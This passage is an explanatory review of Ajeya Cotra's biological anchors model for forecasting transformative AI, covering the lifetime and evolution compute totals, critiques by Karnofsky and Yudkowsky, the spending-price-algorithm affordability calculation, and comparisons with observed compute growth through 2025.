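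Her case against the lifetime anchor includes the data-hungry models and the missing investment described earlier. She adds that it would require AI to jump from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to adding hundreds of trillions, and world growth to jump from about 3% to 30%, with no intermediate stage. She also counts the probability she cut from the low end as nearly a factor of two against the anchor. That seems too much, since a hypothesis that loses 30% of its distribution becomes less likely by a factor of about 1.4. Most of the low weight she gives the anchor therefore has to come from her other reasons.

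For the evolution anchor, Cotra argues that machine learning has already matched some of what animals evolved to do, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation. AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. 1e41 FLOP would also be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, and Cotra points out that experts who are pessimistic about machine learning are rarely thinking of models that large. She can imagine someone defending a 25% chance that 1e41 FLOP isn't enough, but not a 50% chance.

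The median of 1e41 is partly a choice too. Cotra believed engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, which would justify a lower figure. But lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which she found strange for a hypothesis about inefficient search. She also used the higher figure as a "fudge" for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

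In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn's best guess cuts the weight on the evolution anchor to 3% and gives the genome anchor 1% and the lifetime anchor 10%. He still leaves 10% for none of the anchors being enough, so the evolution total is as secure an upper bound in his version as in Cotra's. The cut does make it less likely as an estimate, because the probability that less compute would be enough rises from her 80% to 87%.

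### How the other anchors fill the gap

The neural network anchors apply Cotra's training formula to the brain-sized model described earlier and differ only in horizon length, which is how long feedback takes. The short category runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to 1.7 weeks, and the long from there to 32 years. Total compute rises in proportion to horizon length, so it can vary by nine orders of magnitude across these categories. Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

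Real training would mix short and long tasks in unknown proportions. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what is left goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

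Like the evolution anchor, the long-horizon anchor supposes that a model must acquire abilities, such as learning new skills quickly, that natural selection tested over whole lifetimes. It also assumes that ordinary training methods can find those abilities, and Cotra calls it a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5e8, one for each byte of the human genome. The model would need millions of operations per parameter per step, compared with 1 to 100 in the networks of 2020. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a model. She finds the figure more useful as a hint about how much of a normal network's training has to involve long tasks.

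Accounts of these middle anchors differ. Epoch AI gives medians of 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long one. It also swaps the weights of those two, though the weights of all three middle anchors still add up to 65%.

### Karnofsky's case for bounds

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. He thinks it is unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to become profitable first, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them can automate enough of science. He also doubts that compute is the only major obstacle.

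He contrasts the method with a climate model, which is meant to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature. Cotra's model leaves out known factors that will almost certainly matter, so its median isn't a best guess at the year in the same sense. He argues that the model can still make some probabilities hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
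|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

The later dates depend most on the anchors. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford enormous runs with models ten times the size of a brain, and that by 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky adds that 80 years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote, which leaves a lot of time to solve problems other than a lack of compute.

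These are bounds on how confident a person should be, not on FLOP, and they come from judgment rather than arithmetic. Karnofsky asked himself how surprised he would be if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, and answered "mildly". On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. Someone who used the same FLOP figures but would be more or less surprised could set different ranges.

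The single giant run may bias the date in either direction. Epoch AI suggests treating the date when the run becomes affordable as a soft upper bound, because the run is a brute-force approach and developers may find a better one sooner. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra saw reasons to expect bias in either direction and compromised by using the scenario as a central estimate.

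### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the totals are useful neither as estimates nor as bounds. He makes the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations with other forecasters. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. The computing power needed must fall as knowledge grows, so the available computing power will be enough at some point, but forecasters can't use biology to predict when.

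Yudkowsky compares counting FLOP with counting watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI should have arrived once computers could draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that the FLOP comparison seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

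Yudkowsky's historical example is Moravec's estimate, in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, that the whole brain performs 1e13 operations per second. Moravec extrapolated this figure from the retina and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky presents this as a failed forecast of strong AI for 2010.

Readers who checked the book dispute Yudkowsky's claim that Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary computing power in 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it in 2030. The relevant section's heading puts human equivalence 40 years away, which would be 2028. The 2010 forecast therefore seems to be Yudkowsky's inference about what Moravec ought to have concluded, and it is weaker evidence against brain-based forecasting than he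 suggests.

However, the hardware arrived without the intelligence, and the usual explanation is that Moravec left out the computation for training. Including it doesn't fully fix his figure. A billion seconds at 1e13 operations per second is 1e22 operations, and GPT-3's training used about 30 times that.

Yudkowsky thinks the evolution count repeats the mistake on a larger scale. He remembers someone presenting such a count in about 2006, totaling roughly 1e43, as proof that AI was a long way off. He says researchers who invent architectures and then train them use computation so differently from natural selection that comparing the amounts is pointless.

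Yudkowsky also objects to how Cotra's model handles new ideas. In the model, better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, or by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. If better algorithms did nothing else, a researcher using only 2006 methods could match any 2021 system by using 50 times as much compute. He thinks this is plainly false, because the older methods would have failed at that scale.

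### Hardware as the driver of software

*Biological Anchors* quotes Karnofsky's answer to the comparison with watts. He would take power seriously if AI improved steadily as its useful power consumption rose, if it showed insect-like abilities at about insect levels of power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions. This makes the correlation an empirical claim that people can check without knowing how brains work.

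Carl Shulman gave a broader defence in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. Compute for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so growth in compute probably explains more of the progress. Better hardware also caused much of the improvement in software, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and have a reason to develop methods that use it.

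Paul Christiano estimated that, with modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the actual winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure hardware has mattered more, but Christiano points out that the result depends on the level of play. At the standard of 2015, software matters far more, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far.

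Mark Xu, another participant, proposed a model that fits both results. Each algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, beyond which returns fall steeply. A new algorithm performs about as well as the old one within the old range, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving with compute beyond that range. This answers Yudkowsky's point about 2006 methods, since on Xu's account they were already past the range in which extra compute helps much. Performance could still rise smoothly with compute as long as researchers keep finding the next algorithm in time.

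Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised an objection like Yudkowsky's, found it suspicious that one smooth relation would hold across very different algorithms. But she said that if it did, it would justify using biological anchors as upper bounds. Researchers will match biology when they reach its level of compute if biology uses the best algorithm for that level, and sooner if it uses a worse one. The argument also assumes that evolution didn't find a kind of algorithm that people can't discover. It doesn't help decide whether to count biology's compute over one lifetime or over all of evolution.

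Charlie Steiner replied that hardware can be informative in general even if software advances change the requirement for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude. The chess figures can't rule that out, because they cover one narrow task over about 20 years. Later evidence has favored the defenders on this point, and Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that most of the assumptions critics had challenged held up, though the headline date did not.

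Yudkowsky's view is closer to the range reading than his objection suggests. According to *Biological Anchors*, he reluctantly places the right figure for training between the figure for evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and the figure for a childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from experience. He expects new methods to move AI towards the childhood end, so he thinks Cotra's dates are too late.

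### Spreading probability below a ceiling

An upper bound can affect a forecast even if nobody trains a model that way. In the debate over Yudkowsky's essay, one critic suspected that nothing would change if evolution had taken 1e60 operations instead of 1e43. A defender of the anchors replied with a simple calculation.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that 1e23 FLOP isn't enough and that 1e43 is. The requirement lies somewhere in those 20 orders of magnitude, and the forecaster has no reason to favour any of them, so each gets a 5% probability. If the upper bound were 1e63 instead, there would be 40 orders of magnitude, and each would get 2.5%. A developer who can use 1e27 FLOP then has a 20% chance of success in the first case and 10% in the second.

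The same method works with Cotra's figures. There are 18 orders of magnitude between AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and the evolution total of 1e41. If 10% goes to the possibility that even 1e41 isn't enough, spreading the remaining 90% evenly gives each order of magnitude 5%. The cumulative probability then reaches 50% at 1e33 FLOP. Cotra puts her largest single weight on an anchor with a median of 3e34, so a forecaster who knew only the two ends would get a central figure fairly close to hers.

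If the ceiling is really 1e47, the top of the range that Erdil's correction for luck allows, each of the 24 orders of magnitude gets 3.75% probability, and the halfway point rises by more than three orders of magnitude, to about 2e36. Raising the evolution anchor to 1e47 in Cotra's weighted model would move only the 10% of probability attached to it. Errors in the evolution count therefore matter much more to someone who uses it as a ceiling in this way.

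The critic called the argument wild. He said that rerunning evolution with a tiny fraction of the necessary compute has almost no chance of working, and that how much compute evolution used has nothing to do with whether neural networks succeed at some scale. The defender replied that he meant only a first guess for someone with no other information, and that people routinely achieve reductions as large as 1e40 to 1e30 when they improve on a slow algorithm. An even spread seems reasonable to me as a first guess, but it ignores the other information a forecaster usually has.

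### Whether either total is a true bound

We have no good reason to treat the lifetime total as a floor, which would require that no learning method could learn more per operation than a growing brain does. Carlsmith's figure for the brain isn't a minimum, and Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect that a better design would need fewer operations. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount of work in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A sequential machine can always imitate a parallel one with the same number of operations, but a parallel machine often can't imitate a sequential one that way, so some tasks should take a chip fewer operations.

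Cotra's cut-off of 1e23 FLOP applies only to the methods of 2020, and she expected that even less compute might be enough in later years.

The lifetime total could be an upper bound only if developers can build a system that learns as well as a newborn. They couldn't in 2023, when GPT-4's training used about 20 times that total without transforming the economy.

The evolution total has a better claim to be a ceiling, because a developer with enough compute could in principle repeat the whole process. That claim depends on several premises:

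- The count includes everything a rerun would need, such as a world for the animals to live in.
- Intelligence didn't take extraordinary luck to evolve.
- Developers know how to set up a search that contains a working design and is at least as good as natural selection.
- They can do enough of the work in parallel to finish within a useful time.

If all four hold, any better idea can only lower the requirement. If the first or second fails, there is still a ceiling, but a higher one. If developers can't set up the search, no amount of compute will be enough on its own. Ahuja and Schmidt's proposal to lower the ceiling to 2e40 FLOP would matter much less than any of these, since it removes less than one order of magnitude even if their energy calculation is right.

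By Cotra's own numbers, 1e41 FLOP is a soft upper bound. She gives 80% of the weight to anchors that require less compute and 10% to the evolution anchor, whose median is 1e41 FLOP. The probability that 1e41 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods is therefore at most about 85% (80% plus half of 10%).

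## Turning a compute total into a year

An anchor's total becomes a date when some developer can pay for it. In year t, the condition is

W(t) × P(t) ≥ R ÷ A(t)

W is the number of dollars a developer is willing to spend, and P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. R is the 2020 training requirement, with a median of 1e28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor and 1e41 for the evolution anchor. A is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020, so if A is 10, a developer needs a tenth of R.

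The left side is the physical computation a developer can afford, and the right side is what the anchor still requires by that year. Moving A to the left gives W × P × A ≥ R, which compares effective compute with a fixed target. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an analysis for Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, points out that a tenfold gain in any of the three terms has the same effect because they are multiplied together.

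Cotra models each term as a logistic curve, which grows at a nearly constant percentage rate and then levels off as it approaches a limit. Each term therefore needs a starting value, a doubling time and a limit.

| Term | Start | Doubling time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | $1 billion in 2025 | 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's output |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 in 2025 | 2.5 years | 1e24 |
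| Algorithmic gain, lifetime anchor | 1 in 2020 | 3.5 years | 100 |
| Algorithmic gain, evolution anchor | 1 in 2020 | 2 years | 100,000 |

### The price of computation

In 2020 a V100 chip rented for about $1 an hour, and Cotra assumed that training would use about a third of the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. A dollar therefore bought about 1.2e17 FLOP, which is close to the price of AlphaStar's training compute. Doubling 1e17 twice gives the 2025 figure of 4e17 FLOP per dollar.

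The doubling time of 2.5 years is a compromise between two trends. Compute prices fell more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades, and Cotra thought the recent trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes another of Cotra's reasons, which was that the A100, the chip that replaced the V100 in 2020, improved on it enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years instead of 3.5.

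Cotra also combined the improvements she could foresee over about 20 years. Better transistors would give a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning would give a factor of 6. At least half of that factor of 6, on a log scale, would come from moving data more efficiently, and the rest from using less precise numbers. If chip designs then changed more slowly, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more chips, buyers could use each chip for longer, and mass production would make chips cheaper. She allowed a factor of 2 for each of these three effects.

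3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, so the foreseeable improvements roughly support her setting. After 2040 she relies more on technologies that might not work out, such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits. She called the price forecasts the numbers in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", since she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts. She also thought they became much less certain after about 2040. At her settings, the price falls by 7 orders of magnitude from 2020 to the limit, and about 4.6 of those come after 2040.

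### What a developer would pay

The model starts in 2025 because Cotra expected a burst of spending before then. Spending would have to double every six months, or ten times in five years, to grow from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion. She thought excitement about deep learning would support training runs costing a few hundred million dollars even if they earned little at first.

She based her estimate of spending in 2040 on what a company could raise. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash, and their stock market values were about ten times as large. She guessed that a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a project that might produce a transformative model, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. But the project would also have to pay for staff, data and smaller experiments, so it might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation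 for its final training run. She settled on $100 billion for that run.

If spending grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, it doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, while Hadshar lists Cotra's figure as 2.5. The difference moves the lifetime date by only a few months and doesn't affect the evolution date, because spending reaches its ceiling decades before that date.

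Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, based on two American megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost a total of about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. She assumed that output would grow by 3% a year, so the cap rises from $210 billion in 2020, when US output was about $21 trillion, to $2.2 trillion in 2100.

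The 1% cap is less cautious than it looks because it covers only the final training run. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as that run, it would use 2% to 10% of a year's output. The low end is comparable to the megaprojects' share, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's. But AI could make the economy grow faster than 3% a year before transformative AI arrives, which would raise the cap in dollars.

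Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a programme on Apollo's scale, spending $244 billion a year for three years, could use H100 chips to complete a 100-day training run of about 1.2e29 FLOP. That is more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median, but nearly a trillion times smaller than the evolution anchor's.

### Better algorithms

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers. They measured how much computation later models needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best model needed about 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They also reported that commercial software for a type of optimisation problem had halved its solving time every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held fixed.

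Cotra assumed slower progress, with the compute needed to train a transformative model halving every two to three and a half years. Researchers can test whether a change helps a program classify images, but they couldn't test whether it reduced the compute needed for a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Progress would have to carry over from easier tasks. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These are good reasons to expect slower progress, but they don't establish how much slower, and Cotra spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the model. Hadshar cites a later Epoch AI estimate of a halving time of about nine months.

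Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time, which is how long better algorithms take to halve the computation needed for training, and its own limit on the total reduction. She reasoned that if training already needs little computation, better algorithms have less waste to remove. The last column below is calculated from her settings, assuming steady progress until the limit.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Room to improve | Limit reached |
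|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 2043 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 2 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 2050 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 3 | 2040 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 4 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 2053 |

These settings imply that algorithmic progress essentially ends by mid-century. For the rest of the century, only cheaper chips and larger budgets bring transformative AI closer.

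Cotra also considered breakthroughs that make an impossible training problem feasible. Such a breakthrough would reduce the chance that none of the anchors is enough, and her model lets a user set that chance lower for 2100 than for 2025. The halving times don't include these breakthroughs.

### Both anchors by decade

In the calculation for 2030, spending has doubled two and a half times since 2025, from $1 billion to $5.7 billion, and FLOP per dollar has doubled twice, from 4e17 to 1.6e18. Multiplying the two gives about 9e27 FLOP. Ten years of algorithmic progress have also cut the lifetime requirement about sevenfold, from 1e28 to 1.4e27 FLOP, so a developer can afford that much compute.

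The table repeats this calculation for each decade. For simplicity, each term grows at a constant rate until it reaches its limit, and each anchor's requirement starts at its median.

| Year | Budget for one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Lifetime requirement | Evolution requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 | 4e27 | 2e40 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6e18 | 9e27 | 1.4e27 | 3e39 |
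| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6e19 | 5e30 | 2e26 | 1e38 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4.1e20 | 2e32 | 1e26 | 3e36 |
| 2060 | $690 billion | 6.6e21 | 4e33 | 1e26 | 1e36 |
| 2070 | $920 billion | 1e23 | 1e35 | 1e26 | 1e36 |
| 2080 | $1.2 trillion | 1e24 | 1.2e36 | 1e26 | 1e36 |
| 2090 | $1.7 trillion | 1e24 | 1.7e36 | 1e26 | 1e36 |
| 2100 | $2.2 trillion | 1e24 | 2.2e36 | 1e26 | 1e36 |

The lifetime anchor's training run becomes affordable in late 2027, when it would cost about $2.5 billion. The evolution anchor's becomes affordable in about 2078, when it would cost more than $1.1 trillion. The median compute estimates are 13 orders of magnitude apart, but the dates differ by only about 50 years because each order of magnitude takes only a few years to cover while the terms are growing.

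AlphaStar used about 1e23 FLOP. The lifetime anchor's median is 5 orders of magnitude above that, and the evolution anchor's is 18 orders of magnitude above it. The two dates depend on different things, so the next table splits each distance among the three terms.

| Orders of magnitude gained since AlphaStar | Lifetime, by late 2027 | Evolution, by 2078 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets | 3.4 | 6.1 |
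| Cheaper computation | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| Better algorithms | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 18.0 |

Larger budgets account for most of the increase in compute needed to reach the lifetime anchor, and nearly all of that contribution comes from the jump to $1 billion by 2025. The lifetime anchor's date therefore depends mainly on how quickly companies were expected to raise their spending in the early 2020s, and the long-run limits have almost no effect on it.

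Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* leaves out algorithmic progress and has the largest training run passing the anchor that requires the least compute in about August 2030. Cotra's settings give a similar date, early 2030, if algorithms don't improve. However, the projection must use a higher median for this anchor than 1e28 FLOP, because it already has about 5e28 FLOP available in 2030 and still places the anchor out of reach.

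### Why the limits decide the evolution date

Cotra's limits allow, by 2100, budgets 6.3 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's, FLOP per dollar 7 orders of magnitude above its 2020 level, and algorithms 5 orders of magnitude better. The total is 18.3 orders of magnitude, and the evolution anchor needs 18. Lowering any one of these limits by more than 0.3 orders of magnitude would push the date past 2100.

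Epoch AI and *Transformative AI and Compute* both describe the limit on compute prices as six orders of magnitude of improvement. Starting from 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, that gives 1e23. One percent of US output in 2100 would then buy about 2e35 FLOP, which is 5.7 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor's median of 1e41. Better algorithms can make up only 5 of those orders of magnitude, so the median remains unaffordable in 2100. If the economy kept growing at 3% a year and nothing else changed, it would become affordable around 2150.

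Cotra's spreadsheet instead sets the maximum at 1e24, seven orders of magnitude above the 2020 price and 6.4 above the 2025 one. The same share of output then buys about 2e36 FLOP, and algorithms have to supply 4.7 of their 5 orders of magnitude. Setting the maximum exactly six orders of magnitude above the 2025 price makes it 4e23 and puts the date just after 2100. The date therefore ranges from 2078 to about 2150 depending on how one reads "six orders of magnitude".

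The constant rates in the decade table also make the evolution date slightly too early. A logistic curve slows as it approaches its limit, so FLOP per dollar would be only about half its maximum in 2078. With ordinary logistic curves for all three terms, the evolution median becomes affordable in about 2082. The lifetime date hardly changes, because all three terms are still far from their limits then.

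Removing the limits has a much larger effect. Epoch AI's central projection passes 1e41 FLOP in about 2071 and reaches 2e43 by 2080, without counting any algorithmic progress. The 2080 figure is more than ten million times what Cotra's settings allow for that year. Epoch's projected compute grows by 2.5 to 2.8 orders of magnitude per decade from 2050 on, about as fast as Cotra's price and spending terms would grow together if neither had a limit.

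Probably no one could afford such a run. Even at Cotra's maximum of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, 1e41 FLOP costs $100 quadrillion, or about 450 times her projected US output for 2100. The evolution anchor gives a date this century only if computation becomes far cheaper than she allows or algorithms reduce the requirement.

### From separate curves to one probability

The dates so far use only the median of each anchor's distribution. The whole distribution gives a probability for every year, and these probabilities form a rising curve. Cotra's model multiplies each anchor's curve by that anchor's weight and adds the results.

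If a developer can afford 2e32 FLOP in 2050 and algorithms have improved by a factor of about 33,000, effective compute is about 7e36 FLOP. This is 4.2 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor's median of 1e41 FLOP. If the anchor's distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, about 20% of it lies below 7e36 FLOP. The anchor has a weight of 10%, so it adds about two percentage points to the overall probability for 2050.

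Doing the same for every anchor gives a rough reconstruction of Cotra's forecast. The table uses a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude for the evolution anchor and three for each of the others. This simplifies her actual distributions, which have different shapes. The entries are percentage points, and the columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Anchor | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
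|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20 | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Genome | 10 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30 | 1 | 18 | 28 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Evolution | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Reconstructed total | 90 | 10 | 54 | 80 |
| Cotra's model | 90 | 8 | 47 | 78 |

The reconstruction is a few percentage points too high, mostly in 2050, but it shows where the probabilities come from. The lifetime anchor matters most for early dates. It contributes about three of the ten percentage points for 2030, despite having only a twentieth of the weight, because so much of its distribution lies at amounts of compute attainable by then. It adds almost nothing more after 2050.

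The evolution anchor contributes about two points by 2050 and five by 2100. Affordable compute will have just passed the anchor's median by 2100, so about half of its distribution will still be out of reach. This is one reason the total stops at 78% instead of approaching 90%. The long-horizon anchor accounts for about three more points of that gap. The remaining 10% is the chance that none of the anchors is enough, and cheaper computation alone doesn't reduce it.

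In the reconstruction, the middle anchors account for 47 of the 54 percentage points in 2050, and the lifetime and evolution anchors together account for about 7. Cotra's median of 2052 comes mainly from the medium-horizon and short-horizon networks, which have half of the total weight and become affordable in the 2030s and 2040s. The median falls between the lifetime anchor's date of 2027 and the evolution anchor's date of 2078, but it isn't an average of them.

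## Checking the forecast against what happened after 2020

Cotra's settings imply that a developer could afford a training run of about 4e26 FLOP in 2025. The largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. The run used about a quarter more physical compute than Cotra had forecast five years earlier.

Some of this accuracy was luck, because Cotra's overestimate of spending roughly cancelled out her underestimate of how much computation a dollar buys. In 2022 she concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. If prices then fell as she expected, her $1 billion budget for 2025 would have paid for about eight training runs the size of Grok 4's.

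### Growth in each term

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks Cotra's date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. By Crox's comparison, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected a factor of 3.6.

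| Source of growth | Forecast, per year | Observed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets and cheaper chips | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Longer training runs | not included | 1.4 times |
| Better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The figure for longer runs comes from Epoch AI, and the first row follows from the others by division. On a log scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. The rest comes from developers training each model for longer, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had included.

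Crox's own totals are further apart. He gives 2.5 for the original version of Davidson's interactive model and about 12 for what happened, because he puts the growth in physical compute at four to five times a year. His figures for algorithms match Alexander's.

A single yearly rate also hides the slowdown in Cotra's forecast. She expected spending to jump until 2025 and then double every two years, so her forecast for physical compute grows by a factor of only 1.9 a year after 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year. If training runs keep pace with the data centres, physical compute will exceed her forecast too.

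Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Growth in training compute may then slow unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

### Why the forecast for algorithms was too low

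Growth of 30% a year halves the compute needed for a given result every 2.6 years. Cotra's main source, the study of image classifiers described earlier, found a halving time of 16 months, or growth of 68% a year. She lengthened it because she expected slower progress on a transformative model. Growth of 200% a year means a halving time of seven and a half months. On a log scale, about a third of the error therefore came from Cotra's adjustment, and the rest was already in the 16-month figure she started from.

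Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, a 2013 review of six fields by Katja Grace, written largely before the deep learning boom. Cotra didn't examine it in detail, but Paul Christiano, who knew the results, thought they fitted the compute needed for a given result halving every 13 to 36 months. Even halving every 13 months is a gain of only 90% a year. But the study of image classifiers also reported faster progress on some other kinds of system. In translation, a newer model needed 61 times less compute than one from three years before. That is nearly a fourfold gain a year, which is faster than the observed rate.

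Alexander attributes the low figure for image classifiers to the choice of task. He says later research showed that measured algorithmic progress is an order of magnitude slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, than on hard ones. He counts matching AlexNet's 2012 accuracy as easy and building the most capable model in the world as hard.

The threefold estimate is uncertain. Hadshar cites a halving time of nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Crox uses 1.5 in his conservative scenario, because some critics think Epoch AI's method confuses reducing the compute needed for existing performance with making new, larger models better. He also considers that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have raised the rate to ten times a year or more.

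Effective compute treats an algorithmic improvement as a multiplier that applies at every scale, but two kinds of improvement do not work that way. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperforms older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale, so small-scale comparisons may understate its benefit. Developers also gain some efficiency by tuning the settings of one particular model, and these gains may disappear with the next model, so counting them may overstate progress.

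### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve along trends that AI doesn't affect. In Davidson's model, both improve faster once AI can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, and AI can then automate more tasks. The model tracks the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily automate. Davidson's best guess was that raising that share from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute.

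According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox took 2040 as the model's original estimate for full automation of the economy, then made two changes.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

His headline date of 2030 is the average of the dates from three scenarios that make different assumptions about whether growth slows. The dates range from 2026 to 2035.

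Faster growth alone brings the model's date only to late 2034, although Alexander describes the 2030 date as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model. Reaching 2030 also requires Crox's second change, which lowers the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that the leading models of late 2024 had used about 1e27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them, and following that curve up from 2.5% gives 2e32 FLOP.

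Crox admits the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence. He cites a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which late-2024 models matched researchers given about four hours on machine-learning problems. He also says a true share of 0.25% or 15% would shift the dates substantially. So correcting the growth rates brings the forecast into the range people now discuss, but getting to 2030 also takes a new guess about the requirement. Even the lower requirement is 200 million times the lifetime count, and much closer to Cotra's middle anchors than to either biological total.

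### Cotra's revisions

In 2022 Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier she had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote scientist does, but by 2022 she thought a model that automated most of AI research would be enough, because it would quickly produce the rest. For example, if the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and then got AI researchers that made it work ten times as fast, the wait would fall to one year.

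The lower bar also shortened the training she had in mind. Her longer horizons had come mostly from the idea that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, which might require training on many long learning tasks. She now thought an AI researcher could do without such training, since code is plentiful and gives quick feedback, though she hadn't seen evidence that the training itself now took little compute. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that simply scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

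DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study pushed her the other way. Her training formula assumed that the data a model needs grows with the 0.8 power of its number of parameters. The study found that, for the best use of compute, data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. This means a model of a given size needs more data and more compute to train.

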